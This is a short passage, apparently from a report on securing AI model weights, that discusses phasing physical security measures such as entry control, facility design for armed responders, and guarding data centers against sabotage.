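Nevo and colleagues generally advise companies to put one security level's controls in place properly before investing in the next, but they say a company that needs to move up several levels within a few years should start the slow measures in parallel. Guard posts, thick walls and a vetted force all take a long time to put in place. A company that plans to isolate its best model in 2028 should therefore design the building for armed responders now, but it needn't pay for a full shift of them until the isolated network is close to ready.

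Facilities should adopt ordinary entry control well before armed guards. It is relatively cheap, and it works against dishonest employees, nosy tenants and people who plant devices, all of whom are more likely threats than a raiding party.

Sabotage could be a separate reason to hire armed guards. The Modern War Institute at West Point describes data centers as large, fixed and expensive targets that depend on local power and water, and notes that an attack also harms every organization that relies on them. A company that runs critical services may therefore need armed guards before it has finished securing its weights, but it should judge their cost by the damage from sabotage they could prevent, not by the thefts they could prevent.
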